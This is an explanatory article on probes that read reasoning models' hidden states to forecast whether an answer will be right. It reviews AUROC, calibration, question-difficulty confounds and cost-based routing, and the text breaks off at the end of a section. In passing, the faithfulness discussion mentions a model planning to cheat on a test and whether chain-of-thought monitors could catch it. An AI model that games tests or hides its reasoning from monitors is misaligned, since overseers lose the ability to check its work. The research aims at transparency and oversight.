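# Early signs of success in reasoning models' hidden states: what they mean for transparency and for control during inference

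## What is being predicted, and how hidden states are read

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples, and such a model may write thousands of words on a hard mathematics problem. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have reported that a small classifier can use a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, to predict how the writing will end. If so, this bears on how far people can trust the written reasoning as an account of what the model did, and on whether they can steer or shorten the reasoning while it runs.

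A classifier may predict whether an attempt will reach the right answer, or which answer it will give. It may be able to do one without the other. In these experiments, researchers count an attempt as successful if its final answer matches a reference solution, even if the answer was a lucky guess. A careful derivation with a slip in the last line counts as a failure. The problems are usually in mathematics or logic, where answers are easy to check.

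### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. It cannot take a token back. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest", which leaves few true endings. GPT-4 completed it with a false one.

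Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture. Each token enters as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes through a fixed stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, describe each layer as adding something to a running total:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part (a small neural network) transforms what is already there. The vector h(ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ for that token. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one of the models Azaria and Mitchell studied, has 32 layers, each with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. That makes about 131,000 numbers for every token, while a reader sees only a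 word or part of one.

Because a model has a fixed number of layers, it can carry out only so many sequential steps before it must produce a token. Writing intermediate tokens gets around this limit. Suppose a task needs D sequential steps and the model has L layers. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) gives the intuition that a generated token can save the work of the first L steps, so the next pass can carry out another L, and about D/L extra tokens are enough. With 32 layers, a task of 320 steps would need around ten. This is a best case, since it assumes that every layer completes one useful step and that the token carries the whole result forward. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) lists partial sums, loop counters and flags as examples of what a written token can hold. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a formal construction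 in which a transformer of constant depth solves inherently serial problems by writing intermediate tokens.

*CoTFormer* (2023) stresses that later thought tokens can attend directly to earlier ones. Because attention works on hidden states as well as on the input words, information can also travel from an early point in the reasoning to a late one without appearing in the text.

### Training a probe

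A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict something, here success or the final answer. To build one for success, researchers run the model on many questions, often several times each, and label every attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They choose a place to read, for instance the last token of the first paragraph of reasoning at layer 20, and save the hidden state h from that place in every attempt. Then they fit a logistic regression:

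p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The offset b is a single number added to that sum. The sigmoid turns the total into a probability p, so a total of 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5 and −2 becomes 0.12. Fitting the probe means searching for the w and b that give correct attempts a high p and incorrect attempts a low one. Fitting does not change the language model. The vector w is also a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction a state lies.

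High accuracy on the training data means very little, because a logistic regression with 4,096 weights and a few hundred attempts can usually separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels are random. The test has to use attempts at new questions, since attempts at the same question resemble one another. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports having let near-copies of the test examples into the training set in earlier work, which inflated the results.

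It also helps to keep the probe simple, because a large enough network, given the hidden state of a mathematics question, might solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the model's. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence of what the model had already worked out. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend the least expressive probe that works. For predicting success, this seems to sacrifice little accuracy. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed their probes an extra layer, but in many cases their search selected a purely linear one.

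### Scoring the forecast

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe because if a model solves 95% of its questions, a probe that always outputs "correct" is 95% accurate but useless. Most studies instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random incorrect one. Suppose three correct attempts receive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect attempts receive 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six ways to pair a correct attempt with an incorrect one, the correct attempt scores higher in five (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

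Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a probe assigns a 0.8 probability of success to 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed, and a 0.3 probability to another 100, of which 30 succeed. The gap between prediction and outcome is 0.2 for the first group and zero for the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, which here is 0.1.

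A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all five scores in the AUROC example changes the probabilities but not the ranking, so the AUROC is still 0.83. The ranking is enough for picking the best of several finished attempts. A rule like "stop once the probe reaches 0.9" also needs calibration, at least if whoever sets the threshold wants to know in advance how often the rule will go wrong.

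### From trivia to reasoning in progress

The idea is older than reasoning models. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 assigned to their answers were not well calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found better calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. They measured two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer it has proposed is true or false. P(IK), short for "I know", is predicted from the question alone, before the model attempts an answer. For P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model, through an added output, to predict what share of them would be right.

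P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86 on held-out trivia questions, but when trained only on trivia, it reached just 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. P(IK) is not strictly a probe, because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model along with the new output. Some of its predictive ability may have come from that training.

They also saw that the predictor might have learned only which questions are hard for anyone, a problem the field has faced ever since. To check, they took two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. The score therefore reflects something specific to the model, but the difference on these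 questions is about six percentage points.

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states, without changing the language model itself. They wrote or collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34, and ran them through two models. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing would give 50%. The same classifier given sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller model, got 54%, so the wording of the statements alone was not enough to tell true from false. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 62.5%, which suggests that the classifier had found real structure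 and had not just memorised its examples.

Results were weaker on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. Accuracy was at most 64%, although the AUROC reached 0.76. The classifier ranked the sentences fairly well but was poorly calibrated, scoring most of them too high. When Azaria and Mitchell set the cut-off on a separate portion of the sentences, accuracy rose to about 71%.

Both studies assessed a short answer, a question or a finished statement. Later work examines reasoning that is still under way. Zhang and colleagues read hidden states at each intermediate answer in a long chain of thought. Other researchers have tried to forecast success much earlier, in one case after only four tokens of reasoning. Kirin has applied the method to a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. In all of this work, the main alternative explanation is that the signal tracks only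 how hard the question is. Such a signal could still help decide when to decline to answer, but it could not be used to choose between two attempts at the same question.

### Three meanings of "the model knows"

The titles in this literature use the verb "know" freely, and it covers three claims that need separate evidence.

A probe shows only that an outsider can decode the information from the hidden states. The model itself may never use that information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which the hidden state is a single number equal to the correct label, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of the label minus 2. Class 1 therefore scores −2 or −1, always below class 0's score, so the model always outputs class 0. It is right half the time, while a probe on the same hidden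 state would be right every time.

A probe that predicts success from hidden states can rely on a property that is only correlated with success. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes for grammatical category, which may succeed because the hidden state encodes which word is present, and the word mostly determines the category.

To test the stronger claim that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden states and watch the behaviour. Steering adds or removes a direction during generation, while activation patching replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. The best evidence so far on confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain.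 They computed a direction from the average hidden states of 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, then added or subtracted it on 500 other questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% of the time at the strongest high-confidence setting.

That effect is large, but it is hard to attribute to confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the trials by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction probably reflects some general tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. The task also involved no chain of thought, so separate experiments are needed to test whether a reasoning model uses an early sign of success to guide a long derivation.

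The remaining claim is that the model can report the information when someone asks. In an early test, Azaria and Mitchell prompted OPT-6.7b to judge the same statements, and its accuracy was about 56% at best, compared with 71% for the classifier reading its hidden states. OPT-6.7b is a small and old model, and newer ones are better at describing their own confidence. Even so, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, though it did help predict when the models would abstain.

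"Latent self-assessment" refers to information in a model's hidden states that an outside observer can use to predict whether the model will eventually succeed. The term does not imply that the model uses this information or can report it.

### Two practical questions

When success can be predicted early from hidden states, the model may in effect have already settled on an answer, with the remaining text only displaying it. Or it may have chosen a good method that could still take every remaining token to carry out. An early forecast of success therefore does not show that the answer already exists.

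The question matters because people would like to read the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is how far the chain of thought describes the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues contrast faithful explanations with merely plausible ones, which seem reasonable to a human reader whether or not they match that computation. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, here mainly by reading its chain of thought. A chain of thought that skips half the steps is not very faithful, but an observer may still be able to tell from it that the model is planning to cheat on a test.

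The other question is whether a system could act on the signal while the model is running. It might decline to answer, start again, or pick the most promising of several attempts. The use that has drawn most attention is reducing computation, because reasoning models are prone to overthinking, which means they keep exploring and re-checking after reaching a correct answer. Researchers can measure how much of the reasoning was needed by cutting it off and requiring the model to answer at once, which produces a forced answer. If the forced answer is already right a fifth of the way through, the rest of the reasoning did not change the outcome for that question. Early exit makes such cutoffs a policy, ending the reasoning before the model would, once a signal such as a probe's score indicates that the answer is ready. This is useful only if the signal is seldom wrong, because stopping on a false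 alarm leaves a mistake that the model might have corrected.

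## Predicting success from the first four tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) found that a probe reading a model's hidden states after four tokens of reasoning can predict whether the final answer will be right, with an AUROC of 0.84. Four tokens is about the length of "Okay, let me", so the model seems to estimate its chance of success before it has written any calculation.

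### The experiment

David used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. According to *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), the problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to number theory, and each has a difficulty label from 1 to 5. David drew an easy half of 750 problems from levels 1 and 2 and a hard half of 750 from levels 4 and 5.

David mainly used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, in its thinking mode. David added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show that a model without special training for reasoning also carries a signal above chance. The models used greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token, so there was one attempt per problem, with a limit of 512 tokens. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones.

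David read the hidden states at ten points, from 4 tokens into the reasoning to 512. At each point, David pooled the last-layer states of the latest four tokens into one vector, so the first vector covers all the reasoning up to that point. Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduced each vector to at most 128 numbers by keeping only its position along the directions in which the states differ most between attempts. This makes it harder for the probe, a logistic regression, to memorise its training data, since there were only about 1,200 training attempts. But PCA ignores the labels, so it can discard a direction that predicts success well but varies little. David trained the probe on 80% of the attempts and tested it on the rest.

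At four tokens, the probe had an accuracy of 76% and an AUROC of 0.84, and both stayed around 0.8 for roughly the first 100 tokens. The AUROC at four tokens was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. By 32 tokens, these had risen to 0.84 and 0.76.

For comparison, David tried to predict success from the length of the prefix and the entropy of the next token, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible continuations. Together, these reached their highest AUROC, 0.59, at eight tokens. The probe's AUROC was more than 0.21 higher at that point and 0.39 higher at 32 tokens. However, this baseline is weak, because all attempts that reach a given point have the same prefix length, and the entropy of a single token near the start may reflect little more than the choice of opening phrase.

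After about 256 tokens, the probe's accuracy seems to fall. David attributes this to which attempts are left. Most attempts at easy problems have finished by then, and the sample shrinks from 1,500 attempts at four tokens to 566 at 512, most of them wrong attempts at hard problems. Two checks support this explanation. Within each half, the accuracy stays nearly level as the reasoning gets longer, and when David kept only the long attempts, the AUROC at early points was still above 0.84.

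### What David infers

David concludes that "latent self-assessment precedes verbalized reasoning". If so, someone reading the chain of thought would learn only later what the hidden states had encoded from the start. David suggests that a system could use this early signal to stop an attempt that seems likely to fail, send the question to another model or a person, or prompt the model to reflect. On hard problems, David writes, Qwen3-8B often detects that it is on a failing path but lacks a way to correct itself.

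The experiment supports much less than this, because David did not test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes, or try halting, rerouting or reflection. The paper lists causal interventions and non-greedy decoding as future work that could show whether the probe captures real self-assessment.

### How far difficulty alone would go

By the fourth token, attention has brought information from the whole question into the hidden state. The probe could therefore be predicting success from the question's difficulty alone. David's study can't rule this out because it has neither a question-only baseline nor several attempts at the same problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) makes this criticism and reports that a rebuilt version of the probe does no better than chance when the question is held fixed.

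David's figures are enough to calculate a rough question-only baseline. This baseline uses only whether a problem came from the easy or the hard half, and predicts "right" for every easy problem and "wrong" for every hard one. With Qwen3-8B's solve rates, it would be correct on 85.1% of the easy problems and 67.9% of the hard ones, or 76.5% overall, compared with 76% for the probe.

Qwen3-8B's solve rates imply about 879 correct attempts and 621 incorrect ones, and the AUROC compares every correct attempt with every incorrect one. In 59.5% of these pairs, the correct attempt is on an easy problem and the incorrect one is on a hard problem, so the easy-or-hard label ranks them correctly. In 4.9%, the reverse is true and the label ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 35.6%, both attempts come from the same half, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The label's AUROC is therefore 0.595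 + 0.178, or about 0.77.

One bit of information about the question, which David fixed before the model had written anything, is enough for most of the rise from 0.5 to 0.84. Leaving out level 3 problems contributes to this by making the two halves more distinct.

The probe picks up more than which half a problem belongs to, since otherwise its AUROC within each half would be 0.5. But each half still mixes two difficulty levels and seven subjects, so finer differences between questions could explain why it is higher. The test portion would also contain only about 22 easy problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong, too few to conclude much from the gap between 0.77 and 0.72.

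### Wrong or unfinished

The 512-token limit also raises doubt about what the label "incorrect" means. Many of the 566 attempts that reached the limit had probably not given a final answer, and David does not say how such attempts were labelled. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) follows a common convention of scoring an attempt as incorrect if a token limit cuts it off before it gives an answer.

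If David did the same, and if the 566 attempts are Qwen3-8B's (the paper does not specify the model), they would make up 91% of its roughly 621 failures. The probe would then mainly predict whether the model finishes within 512 tokens. That is still a prediction about the model, but it depends heavily on the solution's length, which a reader could often guess from the question. It would also call for a different response, because a model that reaches the token limit only needs more tokens, while one whose reasoning has gone wrong may need to start again.

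Other studies suggest that 512 tokens is very little for this model. In *SwiReasoning* (2025), Qwen3-8B scored about 26% on GSM8K's grade-school math problems under the same limit with greedy decoding. A variant called Soft Thinking scored 25% under that limit and 95% with enough tokens to finish. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B used thinking mode on the 284 MATH problems that remained after a first pass without thinking handled the easier ones. It finished 25 within 2,048 tokens and 127 within 4,096.

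These results make David's figures puzzling. A model that solves a quarter of grade-school problems within 512 tokens should not solve 85.1% of easy competition problems within the same limit. Perhaps the reasoning in David's runs was unusually short, or perhaps the grading accepted answers from unfinished chains of thought. The token limit more easily explains the 32.1% on hard problems. For a rough comparison, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the larger Qwen3-32B scored 97.2% on a 500-problem version of MATH.

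### Reading the state before any reasoning

If the signal at four tokens comes from the question, a probe should do about as well with no reasoning tokens. David argues that earlier question-only probes struggled on mathematics, citing *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025). That study used the hidden state at the last token of the question in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its probe was the direction from the average state for questions the model got wrong to the average for those it got right, and it scored each question by its position along that direction. When the direction was found using trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on other trivia and only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K mathematics problems.

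The trivia direction's failure on GSM8K does not show that a question-only probe trained on competition problems would fail on them. That direction was learned from trivia and tested on mathematics, whereas David trained and tested on problems from the same set. The trivia direction even worked for sums like "What is 5 plus 2?", with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the questions alone, using vectors from an unrelated OpenAI model. On trivia, the text classifier beat the hidden-state direction for five of the six models, but it did worse on most new topics. For Llama 3.3 70B, on questions about which country a city is in, the text classifier's AUROC was 0.67 and the direction's was 0.88. The hidden states seem to hold information about the model's own knowledge that carries over between factual topics, even though the wording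 of the question is enough to predict success well on familiar material.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained their probe directly on mathematics. They gave three sets of problems to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model, and chose equal numbers of right and wrong attempts for each set, so that guessing would be 50% accurate. Before the model had written a token, the probe, a small neural network that reads the model's hidden state, predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy. BERT, given only the text, reached 53.5% to 69.1%. Both were most accurate for Llama on olympiad problems, where the text alone gave nearly three quarters of the probe's improvement over guessing.

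Probing later in the reasoning did not always improve accuracy. The same olympiad probe was 75.9% accurate once the chain of thought was complete, slightly lower than before the reasoning began. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy rose from 60% to 69.4%. These experiments share some of David's weaknesses, since Afzal and colleagues also ran each question once and capped the output at 512 tokens.

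The researchers tested whether an early forecast means that the answer is ready by interrupting Llama and asking it to answer in two or three words. On olympiad problems, its answer 30% of the way through matched its answer after full reasoning in only 21 of 100 cases. Yet the probe could already predict success at that point with 73.8% accuracy, about two percentage points less than at the end. Llama had not been trained to answer early, so the test may understate what it had worked out.

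Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did the study closest to David's, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, and also used MATH. They read the hidden state at the tokens between the question and the model's reply. Their models included GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with low, medium and high effort settings. It could write up to 131,072 tokens, so answers should rarely have been labelled incorrect because they were unfinished. For each question, they sampled five answers and predicted whether the most common one would be right.

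| Study | What the predictor reads | Model | AUROC on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | Hidden states after four tokens of reasoning | Qwen3-8B | 0.84 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Hidden state before any reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Hidden state before any reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.74 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Word frequencies in the question | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.77 to 0.78 |

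The models, labels and mix of problems differ, so the match between the scores of 0.84 and 0.84–0.86 is only rough evidence. Still, a score like David's is clearly possible on this benchmark without any reasoning, and counting the words in the question gets within a tenth of it.

Part of the question-only signal is also specific to the model, though it is still the same for every attempt at a question. On about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found a model-specific signal for trivia.

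Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the signal weakens as a model reasons for longer. Averaged over three benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Much of the drop in AUROC comes from AIME, a harder competition, where the test had 30 problems and the model missed only one or two at high effort. AUROC did not drop on MATH. The AMC problems are better evidence of a decline, with AUROC falling from 0.79 to 0.69 on a test set of 2,975.

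### Routing questions between models

Rerouting, unlike the other uses David proposes, can work with a signal about the question alone, because the system has to choose a model before any attempt exists. Lugoloobi and colleagues built such a router. It had five options, namely Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B at each effort setting, with a separate probe for each. For every question it picks the option i with the highest value of

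p(i) − λ·c(i)

where p(i) is the predicted chance of success, c(i) is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If their predicted chances are 0.90 and 0.95, the cheap model wins by 0.88 to 0.75. On a harder question, with chances of 0.50 and 0.95, the expensive one wins by 0.75 to 0.48.

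Sending every MATH test question to GPT-OSS-20B at high effort cost $40.00 and gave 92.0% accuracy. With λ at 0.1, the router reached 92.1% for $12.56, the saving of about 70% that the paper highlights. But always using medium effort saves about as much, with 91.4% accuracy for $11.78. The router has a small but real advantage over that fixed setting, scoring 91.7% for $10.35 with λ at 0.2. When cost was given no weight, the router reached 93.0% for $28.37, still cheaper and more accurate than always using high effort.

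On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, the router matched the best option's accuracy of 93.3% and cost about a third less. On GSM8K, however, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as the router and slightly cheaper.

A router with perfect forecasts of which options would succeed would have scored 95.7% on MATH for $6.37, so better forecasts could still bring large gains. The probes also need training on questions similar to those they will be used on. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a probe trained on MATH reached an AUROC of 0.85 on MATH problems, while one trained on GSM8K reached only 0.54.

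## Repeating the four-token test with the question held fixed

A router only needs a forecast about the question, but a system that abandons attempts partway through needs evidence that the current attempt is going worse than a new attempt at the same question would. To test whether a probe like David's provides such evidence, Bulut rebuilt it on a dataset with 256 attempts at each problem. The rebuilt probe matched David's AUROC when Bulut pooled attempts at all the problems, but fell to chance when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem.

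### Splitting the AUROC in two

Suppose the AUROC covers n pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, where a correctly ranked pair earns 1 and a tie earns 0.5. Of these, a pairs come from the same question and earn W in total, while b pairs come from two different questions and earn B in total. Then

AUROC = (W + B)/n = (a/n)·(W/a) + (b/n)·(B/b)

W/a is the AUROC within questions and B/b is the AUROC between questions. Writing λ for a/n, the share of pairs that come from the same question, gives the formula Bulut uses:

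pooled AUROC = λ·within + (1 − λ)·between

If a score depends only on the question, every attempt at that question gets the same score. All same-question pairs then tie, so the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the score measures difficulty.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten attempts and a hard question correctly in one of ten. A score gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy question and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one. Pairing each of the ten correct attempts with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs.

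| | Incorrect, easy question (1 attempt) | Incorrect, hard question (9 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy question (9 attempts) | 9 pairs, tied | 81 pairs, ranked correctly |
| Correct, hard question (1 attempt) | 1 pair, ranked wrongly | 9 pairs, tied |

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 18 × 0.5)/100, or 0.90. In the formula, λ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99. Although the pooled AUROC is high, the score cannot identify the one failure on the easy question or the one success on the hard one.

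This pattern occurs in real data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that fix software by reading files, editing them and running tests. One agent solved one issue in the Django web framework nine times out of ten and another issue once out of ten, which gives exactly the figures above.

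λ gets smaller as the number of questions grows. If every question has the same number of attempts, λ can be at most 1 divided by the number of questions. It falls below that when questions differ in difficulty, because a question with many correct attempts has few incorrect ones to pair them with. Running each question more often doesn't change this limit. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from five models that answered mathematics and science questions many times each. On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions, so λ was about 0.0095. The score measured how strongly the model favoured its most probable next token, averaged over the response. It ranked 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs correctly, and the pooled AUROC was 0.799. Even a perfect ranking within questions would have added only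 about 0.004 to the pooled AUROC if the ranking between questions had stayed the same.

With one attempt per question, λ is zero because no pair of correct and incorrect attempts can come from the same question. David's experiment had this design, so we can't tell from its AUROC of 0.84 whether the probe detects failing attempts or only hard questions. Bulut points out that researchers can find out by checking whether the probe improves on a question-only baseline, or by running each question many times and comparing attempts at the same question.

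### How high difficulty alone can score

Before testing any probe, Bulut measured how well difficulty alone predicts success for reasoning models, using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 attempts at 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, without using the text of the attempt or the problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was 1 if that attempt had succeeded and 0 if it had failed.

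This crude proxy reached an AUROC of 0.873, with a 95% interval from 0.870 to 0.876. According to Bulut, published probes of internal states score between 0.79 and 0.95. On GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the proxy reached 0.917 for Llama-3.3-70B across 64 questions with 256 attempts at each.

A system couldn't use the proxy on a new question, because it requires the outcome of another attempt. The proxy does show that an AUROC in that range is no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond question difficulty, though it doesn't prove that the published probes rely on difficulty.

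The proxy is useless for comparing attempts at the same question because it always scores incorrect attempts higher than correct ones. If nine of ten attempts succeed, each correct attempt has eight successes among the other nine, while the incorrect attempt has nine. The within-question AUROC is therefore 0, so Bulut uses 0.5, rather than the proxy's own score, as the baseline for no information about the attempt.

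Difficulty can explain a probe's success only if the hidden states contain information about it, and there is good evidence that they do. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on four models' hidden states for 497 olympiad problems, taken before any reasoning, to predict how many tokens one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, would write. Predicted and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79, so even the other three models' states contained a usable estimate of that length. However, reasoning length is only an indirect measure of difficulty, and surface features of the problem explained about half the variation in the probes' predictions.

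### Rebuilding the probe

For the reconstruction, Bulut used a public collection of 128 MATH problems, each with 256 attempts by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The collection contained only text, so Bulut fed the recorded tokens back through the model and saved the hidden states. The rest of the method followed David's, and no problem appeared in both the training and test data.

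The pooled test used eight attempts at each problem, 1,024 in all. After four tokens of reasoning, the AUROC was 0.849, close to David's 0.84, although the interval runs from 0.735 to 0.919. For the within-question test, Bulut used all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems on which outcomes varied enough. These problems account for 94% of all failures, because the model solved most of the other 106 nearly every time. On this test, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527).

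| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The within-question figures are averages over the 22 problems, weighted by each problem's number of failures. Weighting by the number of pairs instead, as in the formula for the pooled AUROC, gives 0.515 at four tokens, with an interval from 0.481 to 0.562. Neither weighting gave a result detectably different from chance at any of the ten points Bulut tested. This is fairly strong evidence against a useful signal at four tokens for the average problem, since the intervals extend no higher than an AUROC of about 0.56.

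The pooled column is harder to reconcile with David's results. David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 for about 100 tokens, while the reconstruction's was no longer distinguishable from chance after 16. Bulut suggests that the early hidden states carry traces of the prompt that fade as the model writes. This does not explain David's plateau, but several other differences might. David trained on about 1,200 different problems, whereas the reconstruction had 128 in total, which is few for learning what makes a problem hard. David's 512-token limit may also have affected the labels. The reconstruction shows that a probe can score 0.84 at four tokens without information about the attempt, but it is weaker evidence about what David's probe detected at 50 or 100 tokens.

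*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found much the same drop. Four models made 32 attempts at each question, and the study applied a linear probe to the hidden states 15% of the way through. Averaged over the models, the AUROC fell from 0.68 across questions to 0.55 within them on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH problems and from 0.72 to 0.52 on logic puzzles. The one exception among the twelve combinations of model and dataset was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where the AUROC was 0.63 across questions and 0.62 within them.

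### The signal that remains

A probe trained on attempts at many different problems will mostly learn difficulty, because difficulty explains most of the variation in its training data, and it could miss a weaker signal about the attempt itself. After the main analysis, Bulut checked for this by training a new probe on hidden states with each problem's average subtracted, leaving only the differences between attempts at the same problem. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens, with an AUROC of 0.490. It reached 0.556 at 32 tokens, then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 through 512 tokens.

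Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, using some attempts at a problem to predict the others. After four tokens, the probes predicted success best on three problems, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. These three account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. The probes did not predict success on the problems the model usually failed, including two with more than 210 failures in 256 attempts.

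In the two problems with the highest AUROCs, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones. Their median length was 2,364 characters in one problem, compared with 15,321 for successful attempts, and 1,299 compared with 5,168 in the other. The model seems to have sometimes skipped most of its reasoning and answered straight away, and the opening tokens already showed which kind of attempt it was. A system could use this information to make the model start again, but a reader would probably notice such an opening too.

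The remaining problem is more interesting because its correct and incorrect attempts were about equally long. Bulut regards it as a real early difference in content, but the evidence is thin. The problem has only 17 failures, and when Bulut shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 probes scored as high as 0.76 in some runs. The probe trained on other problems had an AUROC of 0.33 on this one, so whatever distinguishes its failures is not something the probe learned from the other problems.

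He and colleagues obtained much stronger within-question results, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.94, when they trained on pairs of attempts at the same question and read the hidden states near the end of the reasoning. By then the model has done much of the work and may already have reached an answer, so these results are compatible with finding no signal at four tokens.

### A pre-registered test against a question-only baseline

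Bulut also ran two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 MATH problems to test whether the start of an attempt improves on predictions made from the question alone. Bulut fixed the features, the classifier and the criterion for success in advance, then used the test problems once.

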